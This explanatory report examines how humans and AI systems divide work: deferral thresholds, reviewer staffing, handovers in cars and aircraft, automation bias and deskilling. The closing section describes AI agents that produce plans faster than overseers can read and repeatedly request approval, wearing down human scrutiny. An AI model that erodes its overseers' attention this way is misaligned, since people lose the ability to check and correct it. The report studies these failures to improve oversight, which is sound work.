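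Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. If the AI couldn't process an examination, two radiologists read it as usual. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. Radiologists saw the score from the start, and for scores of 8 to 10 they could switch on marks over suspicious areas after a first look. For about the riskiest 1 per cent of examinations, they were told to call the woman back unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

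Under the default-outcome test, the AI only advised on the diagnosis but acted on staffing, because its score set the number of readers without anyone's approval.

| | With AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
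| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the 44 per cent fall in workload. The other figures come from the final results, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

Cancers found between screenings matter most here, because they include those that the readers missed. The rate was 12 per cent lower with AI, but the difference could be due to chance, as the data are compatible with anything from a 35 per cent decrease to an 18 per cent increase. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20 per cent, and it narrowly did so.

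Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer women had a cancer diagnosed between screenings. Some of the others might have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the least dangerous early cancers, but they acknowledge that some of the intermediate ones could be overdiagnosed.

A score of 10 indicated high risk rather than doubt, but in practice the high-risk cases were also doubtful. The AI gave 3,800 women a 10, and radiologists found only 338 cancers in the whole AI group, so at most about 9 per cent of the women who scored 10 had a cancer that screening detected. Radiologists called back only 39 per cent of the women the AI put in its riskiest group. Recalling all of them automatically would have caused many more false alarms.

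The trial also can't show that the AI could safely clear low-scoring mammograms alone, because a radiologist read every mammogram. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 87 to 90 per cent of the cancers found at screening scored 10. Automatically clearing everything below 10 would have missed the other 10 to 13 per cent. But 45 per cent of the cancers that appeared between screenings had also scored 10, so the AI might have caught some that people overlooked. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, describes another prospective study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI alone found about as many cancers as two radiologists.

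The Swedish result seems to conflict with Agarwal and colleagues' finding that AI help made no difference on average. The trial used AI both to allocate readers and to provide risk scores and marks, so it is unclear which part helped. Its radiologists also had longer to get used to the AI. Detection rose by 20 per cent among the first 80,000 women and by 29 per cent in the whole trial, a difference that Hernström and colleagues think may reflect learning. They also caution that the trial used one AI product and one make of mammography machine, in a programme that already called back few women.

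### When only the hard cases arrive

The clinic's figure of 944 assumes that the person remains 90 per cent accurate on medium scans and 80 per cent accurate on hard ones when they no longer read the easy scans. But a day of only difficult scans might be more tiring, or the person might start to see disease where there is none. If their accuracy fell to 85 and 70 per cent, the total would be 594 + 255 + 70 = 919, one fewer than if they had read every scan.

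Agarwal and colleagues list this as a limitation of their calculation because dividing the cases may change how difficult radiologists expect them to be. The change isn't always harmful. In the Swedish trial, radiologists were shown the risk score partly to make them more alert to cancer in high-risk scans and less prone to false alarms in low-risk ones.

After the system goes live, a clinic can measure the person's accuracy on deferred cases and recalculate the rule. It can also mix some easy cases back into the queue, though this gives the person more cases to read.

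### Confident mistakes

A deferral rule based on confidence can't catch mistakes the software makes with high confidence. Suppose a new scanner produces images that the software misreads, so that it still reports 99 per cent confidence on 100 of the easy scans but gets only half of them right. The total number of correct readings falls from 944 to 895, which is worse than the person working alone. The errors go unnoticed because the deferred cases look normal and nobody sees the others.

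Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* that the AI's confidence shouldn't be the only criterion. They would also consider the patient's history, the stakes and the known weaknesses of the AI and the clinician when deciding whether to send a case to one of them or both together. An AI might clear a bowel biopsy that it confidently judges normal, but a pathologist would check one that it confidently judges cancerous. If a prostate cancer tool is known to miss a rare type of tumour, cases prone to that error would go to a clinician however confident the tool is, though this only works for weaknesses that someone has already discovered.

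Random audits can reveal new problems. If the clinic checks 100 automated scans and the machine is 99 per cent accurate, it should find about one mistake. If accuracy has fallen to 95 per cent, it should find about five. An alarm triggered by four or more mistakes would go off in about 2 per cent of audits when accuracy is still 99 per cent, and in about 74 per cent when it has fallen to 95 per cent. The sample has to be random because checking only the automated cases with the lowest confidence scores would again miss mistakes made with high confidence.

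The auditor also has to be more reliable than the machine. The clinic's reader gets 5 per cent of easy scans wrong, so in an audit of 100 they would make about five mistakes while the machine made one, and most disagreements would be the reader's fault. A panel of readers or a later biopsy gives a better standard to check the machine against.

Audits also help the clinic tell whether the division of work between the machine and people still makes sense. Once the machine takes all the easy scans, the clinic stops learning how well people read them. Audited scans supply that information if the reader judges them before seeing the machine's answer. If they arrive unmarked in the ordinary queue, they also break up the run of hard cases.

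### Groups that are deferred more often

CoDoC deferred a larger share of mammograms to the human reader for women over 70 than for younger women, although it had no information about age. The diagnostic AI gave more false alarms for the older women than the reader did, and CoDoC could identify many of the doubtful cases from the AI's scores alone. Deferral recovered much of the lost accuracy, but the AI and reader combined still didn't outperform the reader alone for this group.

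More frequent deferral can therefore benefit a group, though its members may also wait longer. If a deferred result takes two extra days, and the system defers 60 per cent of older women and 30 per cent of younger ones, the older women wait an average of 0.6 days longer. Forcing the rates to be equal would shorten the older women's wait by automating cases that the system reads badly.

A group with a low deferral rate can still get poor decisions. If the machine is 70 per cent accurate for that group and the available person is 65 per cent accurate, the rule correctly keeps the cases with the machine, and they never appear in the review queue. Changing the threshold won't help this group, which needs a better model or a reader with the right expertise. A clinic can find such groups only if it compares the accuracy of final decisions across groups, as well as deferral rates and waiting times.

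## What has to happen when a case is handed over?

Deferring the right cases helps only if someone then decides them in time. Suppose the bank's software is unsure about any transfer with a fraud score between 0.05 and 0.80, so it freezes the transfer and sends it to an analyst. The analyst needs the authority to release or reject the transfer, since otherwise they would have to pass the case on again. They should be told the score, what made the transfer look doubtful, and that the software has already frozen the money. The bank also has to set a time limit, such as 30 minutes, and choose what the software does if nobody answers by then.

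The person who receives a case may have less authority than the word "escalation" suggests. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the US, employs staff who answer questions from its cars in uncertain situations. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the car's software can use or reject the answer, so it still makes the decision. This protects passengers from a careless answer only if the software can detect one. Seven companies told US senator Ed Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but his office points to a federal investigation of a Waymo incident that casts doubt on this.

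### If nobody answers

| What the software does | When it suits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Waits | Delay does little harm and the situation stays the same, as with a loan application | Cases pile up unnoticed |
| Undoes its last step | The step was temporary and easy to reverse, such as freezing an account | The account loses its protection while still in doubt |
| Stops safely | Carrying on is dangerous and stopping is possible, as in a car | The stopped car gets in other people's way |
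| Proceeds | Stopping or waiting is worse than a likely mistake, as in an aircraft | A mistake takes effect unchecked |

When the analyst doesn't answer, the bank's best default is whatever it would do if it had no analyst. With the earlier costs, it would release payments that score below 0.20 and block those that score above it. A single default for the whole queue would cost more, because the queue contains payments that score 0.06 and payments that score 0.79.

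An advisory system doesn't need a default of this kind, because if its advice comes late or not at all, the person still has their own judgement. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes an experiment on urgent medical decisions, such as whether a patient needs a blood transfusion. In 58 of the 70 cases where the software's recommendation was wrong, participants had already answered before it appeared, and they changed only three of those answers. Correct advice that arrived so late would presumably have had little effect too.

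### How many reviewers are enough?

Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases a day, escalates 8 per cent of them, and each review takes six minutes. The 800 reviews take 80 hours, which requires ten people on eight-hour shifts. If the system escalates 12 per cent, the 1,200 reviews take 120 hours and require fifteen people. The share of cases the software handles alone falls only from 92 to 88 per cent, but the reviewers have 50 per cent more work.

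Even at 8 per cent, ten reviewers aren't enough, because cases arrive unevenly and reviewers can't recover the time they spend idle in quiet spells. If cases arrive at random during the shift and reviews vary in length, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about four minutes with eleven reviewers and just over one minute with twelve. With ten, the queue tends to keep growing.

Now suppose the bank has twelve reviewers and the share rises to 12 per cent. They can finish 960 cases a day, so 240 are left over on the first evening, enough to take the team two hours. After five days the backlog is 1,200 cases, and a new case waits more than a full shift.

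The reviewers could keep up by spending 4.8 minutes on each case instead of six, but they would probably rely more on the software. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts who saw an AI's estimate moved about halfway towards it on average, and time pressure strengthened the effect. If reviewers are hurried, the software may therefore still partly decide the cases it handed over because its output was uncertain.

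This is why a bank has to set its threshold and its staffing together. As the earlier table of imperfect analysts showed, fewer payments are worth reviewing when reviews get worse. Twelve people can handle at most 9.6 per cent of the cases, or about 8 per cent if waits are to stay short. To escalate 12 per cent with a similarly short wait, the bank would need about seventeen people. Otherwise it should drop the reviews that save least, those near the two ends of the asking range.

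Staffing for an average day also fails when one event makes many cases doubtful at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened the traffic lights in nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog that delayed the answers.

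San Francisco's transport authority, SFCTA, counts more than 1,500 robotaxis that stalled in place, at least 63 of which someone had to retrieve. The stalled cars held up one ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a 911 dispatcher who called Waymo's hotline spent 53 minutes on hold. Since July 2026, California law has required companies to let emergency crews reach a person within 30 seconds.

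In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty for 3,000 cars. If 1,500 cars requested help at once and each answer took one minute, the staff would need more than 20 minutes to reply to them all. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the outage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Stopping to wait for help may be safe for one car, but the designer also has to consider what happens if a thousand cars do it together.

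Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had fewer cars. It now tells its cars about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively, and says it has improved staffing for major incidents. Outsiders can't easily check whether there are enough staff to handle the requests, because none of the seven companies told Markey how often their cars need help, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

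### Giving control back to a driver

Some cars drive themselves on motorways but require the person in the driver's seat to take over on request. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the rules for these systems, which can operate at up to 130 km/h on roads that have a barrier between the two directions of traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists.

| Time since the request began | What the car must do |
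|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Show a warning with a sound or vibration, turn off films and other distractions on its screens, and keep driving |
| By 4 seconds | Strengthen the warning and include a vibration |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Begin a *minimum-risk manoeuvre*, which brings the car to a stop with its hazard lights on |
| After stopping | Stay still until the driver moves it |

After a severe failure, the car may start the manoeuvre sooner. It should normally brake no harder than 4 m/s², and it should stop in the safest place it can reach, which may be its own lane. For a known event such as a motorway exit, the car must make the request early enough to stop before the exit if the driver never responds.

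The regulation also requires the car to check in advance that the driver is available. The car must monitor signs such as blinking and head movement, and at least two must have shown within the last 30 seconds that the driver is available. If they haven't, the car warns the driver, and after at most 15 seconds it asks them to take over. When the driver takes hold of the wheel, the car must still confirm that they are attentive before it hands over control, for example by checking that they are looking at the road. This confirmation isn't required if the driver overrides the system by steering, braking or accelerating.

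The ten seconds can't protect anyone from a sudden obstacle. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in that time, but the regulation requires its sensors to detect obstacles only 150 metres ahead, a distance the car covers in about four seconds. The software therefore has to brake or swerve by itself if a crash is imminent. The handover request is suitable when the car can keep driving safely for a while, such as when it is approaching roadworks or the weather is getting worse.

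*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles and reports how long drivers take to respond to a takeover request, measured from the request to their first deliberate steering or braking. Across 1,143 recorded takeovers, the averages for four manufacturers ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Across 520 cases in the research literature, averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds.

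A minority of drivers take much longer than these averages. Drivers also need time after their first movement to steady the car and steer around whatever prompted the request. In the studies that recommended a time limit, drivers took 2.65 seconds on average to respond, and the recommended limit left them another 6 seconds. The total of 8.65 seconds is only slightly less than the UN's ten. Recommendations ranged from 5 to 15 seconds, and several studies found that the commonly used 7 seconds was too short. Too much time can also be a problem, because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm.

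*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports road tests of two cars in which the request for the driver to take over came only about half a second before the car left its lane.

*Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders in SAE Level 3* (2026) warns that a driver may react quickly and still carry out a poorly coordinated manoeuvre. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) concludes that a driver's mental load and spare capacity matter more to how well they drive after a takeover than knowing what is happening on the road. In *Highly automated driving*, the best predictor of whether drivers avoided a collision was their working memory, followed by hand-eye coordination and driving experience. Ten seconds may therefore be enough time for one driver and too little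 for another, which is why Liang and colleagues favour a limit that adapts to the driver and the situation. Nobody has yet established how much extra time each kind of driver needs.

### Taking control from a pilot

With Garmin's Autoland, control passes the other way, from the pilot to the software. Autoland flies a small aircraft to an airport and lands it if the pilot can't. A pilot or passenger can start it with a button. According to The Air Current, it can also start by itself, for example after a prolonged automatic descent, which another Garmin feature begins when cabin pressure falls too low. An aircraft can't stop in the air and wait for help, so the software has to proceed by default.

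Its first reported use in a real emergency came on 20 December 2025, the same day as the San Francisco power cut, when a Beechcraft King Air landed near Denver. Early reports described the pilot as incapacitated, which the Federal Aviation Administration's statement does not mention. The statement, reproduced in AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)*, says that two people were on board, the pilot lost communication with air traffic control, an emergency autoland system was activated and the aircraft landed safely.

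The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, later explained that both people on board were pilots. The cabin suddenly lost pressure as they climbed through 23,000 feet, according to Gate Checked's *Garmin System Autolands King Air Following Pressurization Issue* (2025). They put on oxygen masks, the automatic descent began, and they let Autoland continue. The next day, the aircraft flew on to Oklahoma City at 11,000 feet, according to Thurber's *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (2025). That is low enough to fly without a pressurised cabin, which fits the operator's explanation.

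The landing therefore showed that Autoland works in a real emergency, although the operator says the pilots were conscious and chose not to take control back. Daleo (2026) reports in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* that by October 2026 more than 2,500 aircraft had the system and this landing was still its only recorded activation. One success can't establish how reliable the system is, but the lack of other activations suggests that it seldom takes over without cause.

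### What should the recipient see?

A driver can look at the road, but a reviewer may know little about a case beyond what the software passes on. Just being told that the software has deferred can improve a reviewer's accuracy. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), people classified images that a model had found difficult. They got 61.9 per cent right when told only that the model had deferred, and 58.4 per cent when told nothing. The researchers suspect that people concentrated harder on images they expected to be difficult. Showing people the model's prediction lowered their accuracy, as might be expected given that the model was right on only half of these images.

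The same message can mislead when the software withholds only part of its answer. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians descriptions of patients with severe breathing problems. An AI assessed three possible causes, and the researchers compared treatment decisions on the conditions the AI tended to get wrong.

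| What clinicians saw for these conditions | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's wrong prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| "The model defers to you" | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Deferring prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, or paid more attention to the causes the AI did mention. Better wording alone may not fix this, because the clinicians had already ticked a box confirming that a deferral did not indicate whether the condition was present. Missed treatments rose by 2 percentage points, compared with no AI, among clinicians who had used decision-support software at work, and by 13 points among the others. Practice may therefore help, but the two groups also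 differed in age and profession.

Evidence on whether people should see the software's answer first is mixed. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries swayed shoppers more when they came before customer reviews than after them, while the reviews had the same influence either way. But in *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of diagnosis, clinicians beat those using conventional resources by 9.9 points when the AI gave its opinion first and by 6.8 points when it gave it second, a difference that could be due to chance. That AI was built for collaboration and combined both opinions with a critique, which may have made the order matter less.

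Another option is never to show the reviewer the software's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately and a second person settles any disagreement. Using past decisions from ten datasets, the study calculated that this procedure would be right about 4.5 percentage points more often than people who received the AI's advice. When a person disagreed with the AI and the AI was right, that person adopted its advice only 34 per cent of the time, whereas an independent second person agreed with the AI 71 per cent of the time.

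The procedure did about 10 points better than advice when the AI was right and 12 points worse when it was wrong. On those figures, it does better than advice overall only if the AI is right more than about 53 per cent of the time. The AI was right in 77 per cent of Berger and colleagues' cases, but an escalation queue collects the cases on which the AI is least reliable. If the AI were right on 60 per cent of those, the gain would shrink to about 1.5 points. If the first reviewer and the AI disagreed on a third of the bank's 800 daily cases, the average rate in the ten datasets, the second opinions would also add about 27 hours of review a day.

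## How well do people use advice and supervise action?

An analyst who receives a fraud flag has to decide whether to believe it, while one who oversees software that blocks payments by itself has to notice when it goes wrong and take over. People have trouble with both jobs, for partly different reasons.

### Following wrong advice and missing what the software missed

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion, or rely on the absence of one, despite other evidence. It leads to two kinds of error. In a *commission error*, a person follows wrong advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it. In an *omission error*, a person misses a problem because the software didn't flag it.

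In one of the first experiments on these errors, in the 1990s, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly a simulator in which the automation created opportunities to make both kinds. Making some pilots formally accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but this may only mean that careful pilots tend to feel responsible. The pilots also tended to remember expected cues that never appeared, so a pilot's own account of why they trusted a warning can be wrong.

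*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes a simpler experiment with a comparison group. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Over about an hour, they had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for six others. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

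| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 where the aid was silent | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses, of the 88 where the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses, of all 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid helped overall. On these figures, it raised the students' accuracy by about 13 percentage points when it was right, but lowered it by about 52 when it was silent or wrong. If students had kept behaving the same way, the aid would have stopped helping overall once it failed on about a fifth of events. That estimate is rough because Skitka counted any response to an unannounced event as noticing it, even if the student pressed the wrong button.

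The students guessed that the aid caught 81 per cent of events, when it actually caught 94 per cent, so too much faith in its accuracy doesn't explain their errors. They may have looked at the gauges less once the aid was monitoring them too.

Adding a second person doesn't necessarily help. In later experiments with students and professional pilots, two-person crews still showed automation bias, even when they had been trained to verify what the automation did. Students who were taught about automation bias itself did miss fewer events. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of such experiments, concludes that both novices and experts monitor automation less well when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice doesn't fix this.

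Advice from language models can have the same effect. In 2025, Qazi and colleagues published a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT available. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3 per cent on average, compared with 84.9 per cent for the other half. Because both groups had AI advice, the trial measured the harm from wrong advice and can't show whether the doctors would have done better without AI advice.

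### Responding to an alarm and relying on its silence

The engineering psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways of trusting an alarm. *Compliance* means responding when the alarm sounds, and *reliance* means carrying on without checking when it is silent. False alarms should affect the two in opposite ways. The table compares the two detector settings from the earlier payment example, in which 100 of 10,000 payments are fraudulent.

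| | Lenient detector | Strict detector |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds flagged | 90 | 75 |
| Good payments flagged | 495 | 99 |
| Chance that a flagged payment is fraudulent | 15% | 43% |
| Chance that an unflagged payment is fraudulent | 1 in 940 | 1 in 390 |

A flag from the lenient detector is weaker evidence of fraud than a flag from the strict one, but the absence of a flag is stronger evidence that a payment is good. An analyst who spot-checked 900 unflagged payments would find about one fraud with the lenient detector and two with the strict one. So a well-informed analyst should comply less with the lenient detector when it flags a payment and rely on it more when it doesn't.

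People may act on too few of the lenient detector's flags. If they ignored a third of them at random, they could stop at most 60 frauds, fewer than the 75 that the strict detector flags.

Compliance and reliance aren't always independent. In a 2007 experiment, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley had 32 students do a tracking task while an imperfect alarm helped them monitor a system. Frequent misses seemed to reduce only reliance, but frequent false alarms reduced both. Perhaps the false alarms led the students to distrust the whole device, including its silence. If so, a designer who accepts more false alarms to make silence more trustworthy may not get people to rely on it more.

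### Do people with AI beat the better of the two?

People can also reject good advice, so counting commission and omission errors doesn't show whether advice helps overall. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. They compared people using AI with people alone, and with either people or AI alone, whichever did better. They measured differences in standard deviations, so if scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, a difference of 0.23 would be 2.3 points.

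| People using AI, compared with | Average difference |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of people or AI | −0.23 |
| People alone, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI alone, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

The last two rows, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) highlights, suggest that people add most when they are the stronger partner. An invented example shows how a person working with an AI can do better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. Suppose the AI gets 90 of 100 cases right and the person gets 80. Both are right on 74, only the AI on 16, only the person on 6, and neither on 4. If the person accepts the AI's answer in half of their disagreements, regardless of who is right, together they get 74 + 8 + 3 = 85 right.

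A person who accepted half of the AI's wrong advice would have to accept more than 81 per cent of its correct advice to beat the AI's score of 90. In Berger and colleagues' datasets, people accepted only 34 per cent of the correct advice.

The right comparison depends on what could replace a person using software. A hospital that must have a doctor make the decision should compare the doctor using AI with the doctor alone. A bank that could let the software decide should also compare the combination with the software alone. The second comparison is slightly unfair to combinations, because choosing whichever scored higher in each experiment, the person or the software, tends to select scores raised partly by chance.

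Results varied widely around this average. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall loss or gain in studies from 2022 and 2023. People and software together did worse than the better of the two alone at making decisions, but did better at creating content, such as text. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* adds that the experiments mostly used older software that sorts cases into categories, so the effect sizes may not apply to current language models.

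Newer evidence hasn't overturned the main results. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and Almaatouq (2026) describe an automated version of the review that can add studies as they appear. As of October 2026, its results still showed that people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

The design of the experiments may explain part of the shortfall. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers in the original review. Most of the experiments had no features to help participants learn when to trust the AI, such as feedback on whether their answers were right. Combinations tended to beat the better partner when participants received both this feedback and explanations of the AI's advice, but tended to do worse when participants received explanations without feedback. These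 results come from different experiments, so other differences between them could be responsible. But it is plausible that people can't learn which explanations to believe if they never find out which answers were right. The analyst at the bank has the same problem if nobody reports back on the payments they released.

Berger and colleagues instead combined separate judgements from doctors and AI models. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes their analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed doctors and AI models were more accurate than doctors or AI models alone, because the two tend to make different mistakes. This is consistent with the review's average result, since people and AI can have complementary knowledge even if a person reading the AI's advice makes poor use of it.

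### Bainbridge's argument about supervision

Supervising software that acts is difficult in a different way from using advice, because the person may have nothing to do for long periods and then have to act at once. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why this division of work suits people badly. Much of her argument concerned factories and power plants where computers had taken over routine control.

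Designers automate the tasks they understand well enough to program. The operator gets the rest, including faults the designers didn't foresee. The operator is also supposed to watch the automation, but even a motivated person struggles to concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens.

An operator who supervises software gets less practice at running the plant. If the software needs someone to take over once in every 2,000 hours, an operator who works 40 hours a week would do so about once a year. The plant is probably behaving abnormally when that happens, so the operator needs more skill than usual but has less because of the lack of practice. They also haven't been following the process closely, so they need time to work out what state it is in.

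Bainbridge noted that the first supervisors of automated plants had learned their skills by running the plants manually, and that later generations wouldn't have that experience. Operators get less practice from ordinary work as automation improves, so the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

Bainbridge's argument implies that people recover less well from failures when the software has been doing more of the work. Wickens and colleagues call the overall pattern the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder. Their main evidence is their 2014 pooled analysis of 18 experiments, mentioned earlier. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation, such as software that only analyses a situation and software that also recommends what to do.

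The analysis used rank correlations, where +1 means a measure rose with every increase in automation, −1 means it fell with every increase, and 0 means there was no consistent pattern.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance when the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
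| Performance after the automation failed and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |

People with more automation faced a trade-off between routine work and recovery, and they also tended to be less aware of the situation. The fall in their workload just missed the usual standard for statistical significance, and two experiments found large increases in workload.

The trade-off between routine performance and recovery after automation breaks down looked sharpest between software that helped people analyse a situation and software that also helped them choose an action. In six experiments comparing the two, the correlation was +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with recovery. One explanation is that choosing an action themselves forces people to understand what is happening. However, only two of the six experiments measured recovery, so the −0.90 is weak evidence for a general rule.

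Experiments differ on where automation starts to hurt performance. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), people monitored faster when software found and identified a target but left them to release the weapon than when software did everything. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which tested 30 people, automating the execution of actions made it harder for people to recover when the automation failed. Automating the choice of action reduced workload and improved awareness, but performance was worse when the person and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone.

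Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the effect with licensed nuclear operators, who followed realistic procedures in a full simulator of their control room with different amounts of automation. The operators' awareness of the situation was predicted to fall with more automation, but it rose. Neither their workload nor their performance when equipment failed changed in the way predicted.

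Wickens and colleagues object that the experiment didn't test the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when the automation itself breaks or gives bad instructions. In the experiment, a valve in the plant stuck, but the automation that helped operators work through a procedure kept working. Better automation might well help people deal with a stuck valve.

They also question the measure of awareness, which tested whether operators knew which readings were important. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Eight crews in each group may have been too few to reveal a difference in performance, and the experiment didn't measure routine performance for comparison with performance in failures. When the researchers asked directly whether more automation left operators out of touch with the process, the operators' answers did fit the lumberjack effect.

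*The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning's reply, maintains that the effect may not apply to complex workplaces. Their earlier criticism of the 18 experiments is strong. They show that only one of the four experiments with non-student participants measured recovery after the automation failed. That experiment tested air traffic controllers and found no effect.

Existing experiments don't settle the disagreement. The evidence for the effect comes mostly from students who had practised a simple task for a few hours, and the main test with professionals didn't make the automation fail. The control-room result shows that trained crews can work with more automation without becoming less aware of what matters in a plant, but it is weak evidence about how a crew would cope just after the automation had given a wrong instruction. A designer worried about that case has some reason to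 keep people involved in choosing actions, and a stronger reason to test the failure with the people who will do the job.

### Drivers who supervise a car

Many cars can now steer, accelerate and brake on some roads while the driver watches and stays ready to take over. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, pooled 41 studies of such cars, with 1,482 participants in total. About half the studies took place on real roads and the rest in simulators.

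Supervising the car took about as much mental work as driving it, but drivers looked away from the road more when the automation was on, by about half a standard deviation. They looked more at the instrument panel and also elsewhere, so they weren't just checking the automation.

The evidence that drivers did more side tasks, such as using a phone, is weaker than the evidence on where they looked. In simulators, side tasks rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, but that figure comes from only three groups of participants. On real roads, the increase was small enough to be due to chance. The pattern of results also suggested that journals had published too few studies that found no difference in side tasks. The studies of where drivers looked showed no sign of this problem.

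Experience may make supervision worse. In two of the road studies, drivers who already knew the automation paid more attention to side tasks, so an experiment with first-time users could underestimate the problem. But looking away isn't always dangerous. US guidelines for in-car screens focus on single glances of more than two seconds and totals of more than 12 seconds per task, and the pooled figure doesn't show how many glances were that long. At 110 km/h, a car covers about 60 metres in two seconds. A driver who has been looking elsewhere also knows less about the surrounding traffic when the car signals them to take over, which adds to the delays described earlier.

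### Losing skill

Bainbridge's claim about lost practice is harder to test, because any effect may take months or years to appear. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors check the bowel for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had started using software to mark possible growths on the screen. They looked only at examinations that doctors performed without the software, in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after.

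Before the software was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 patients they examined without it. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Doctors may have got used to waiting for the software's marker to appear. But the study wasn't a randomised trial of exposure to AI, and other things changed at the same time. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies with or without AI in the second period, 74 per cent more than in the first. Busier doctors might find fewer growths for that reason alone, and the patients may have differed too. The study also can't show whether the doctors' skill would return.

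If the result is right, people who use software that advises can lose skill too, not only those who supervise software that acts. The colonoscopy software only advised, and the doctors still held the instrument and made every decision. The loss matters little while the software is available and working, but a lot when the software fails or a doctor has to judge whether it has missed something.

### Do AI agents wear down their overseers?

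In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and argue that overseeing an agent gradually weakens the abilities needed to oversee it. An agent can produce plans, commands and messages faster than anyone can read them, and it repeatedly asks for approval, so the person stops paying close attention and starts to use shortcuts. In one study they cite, experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its automated tests.

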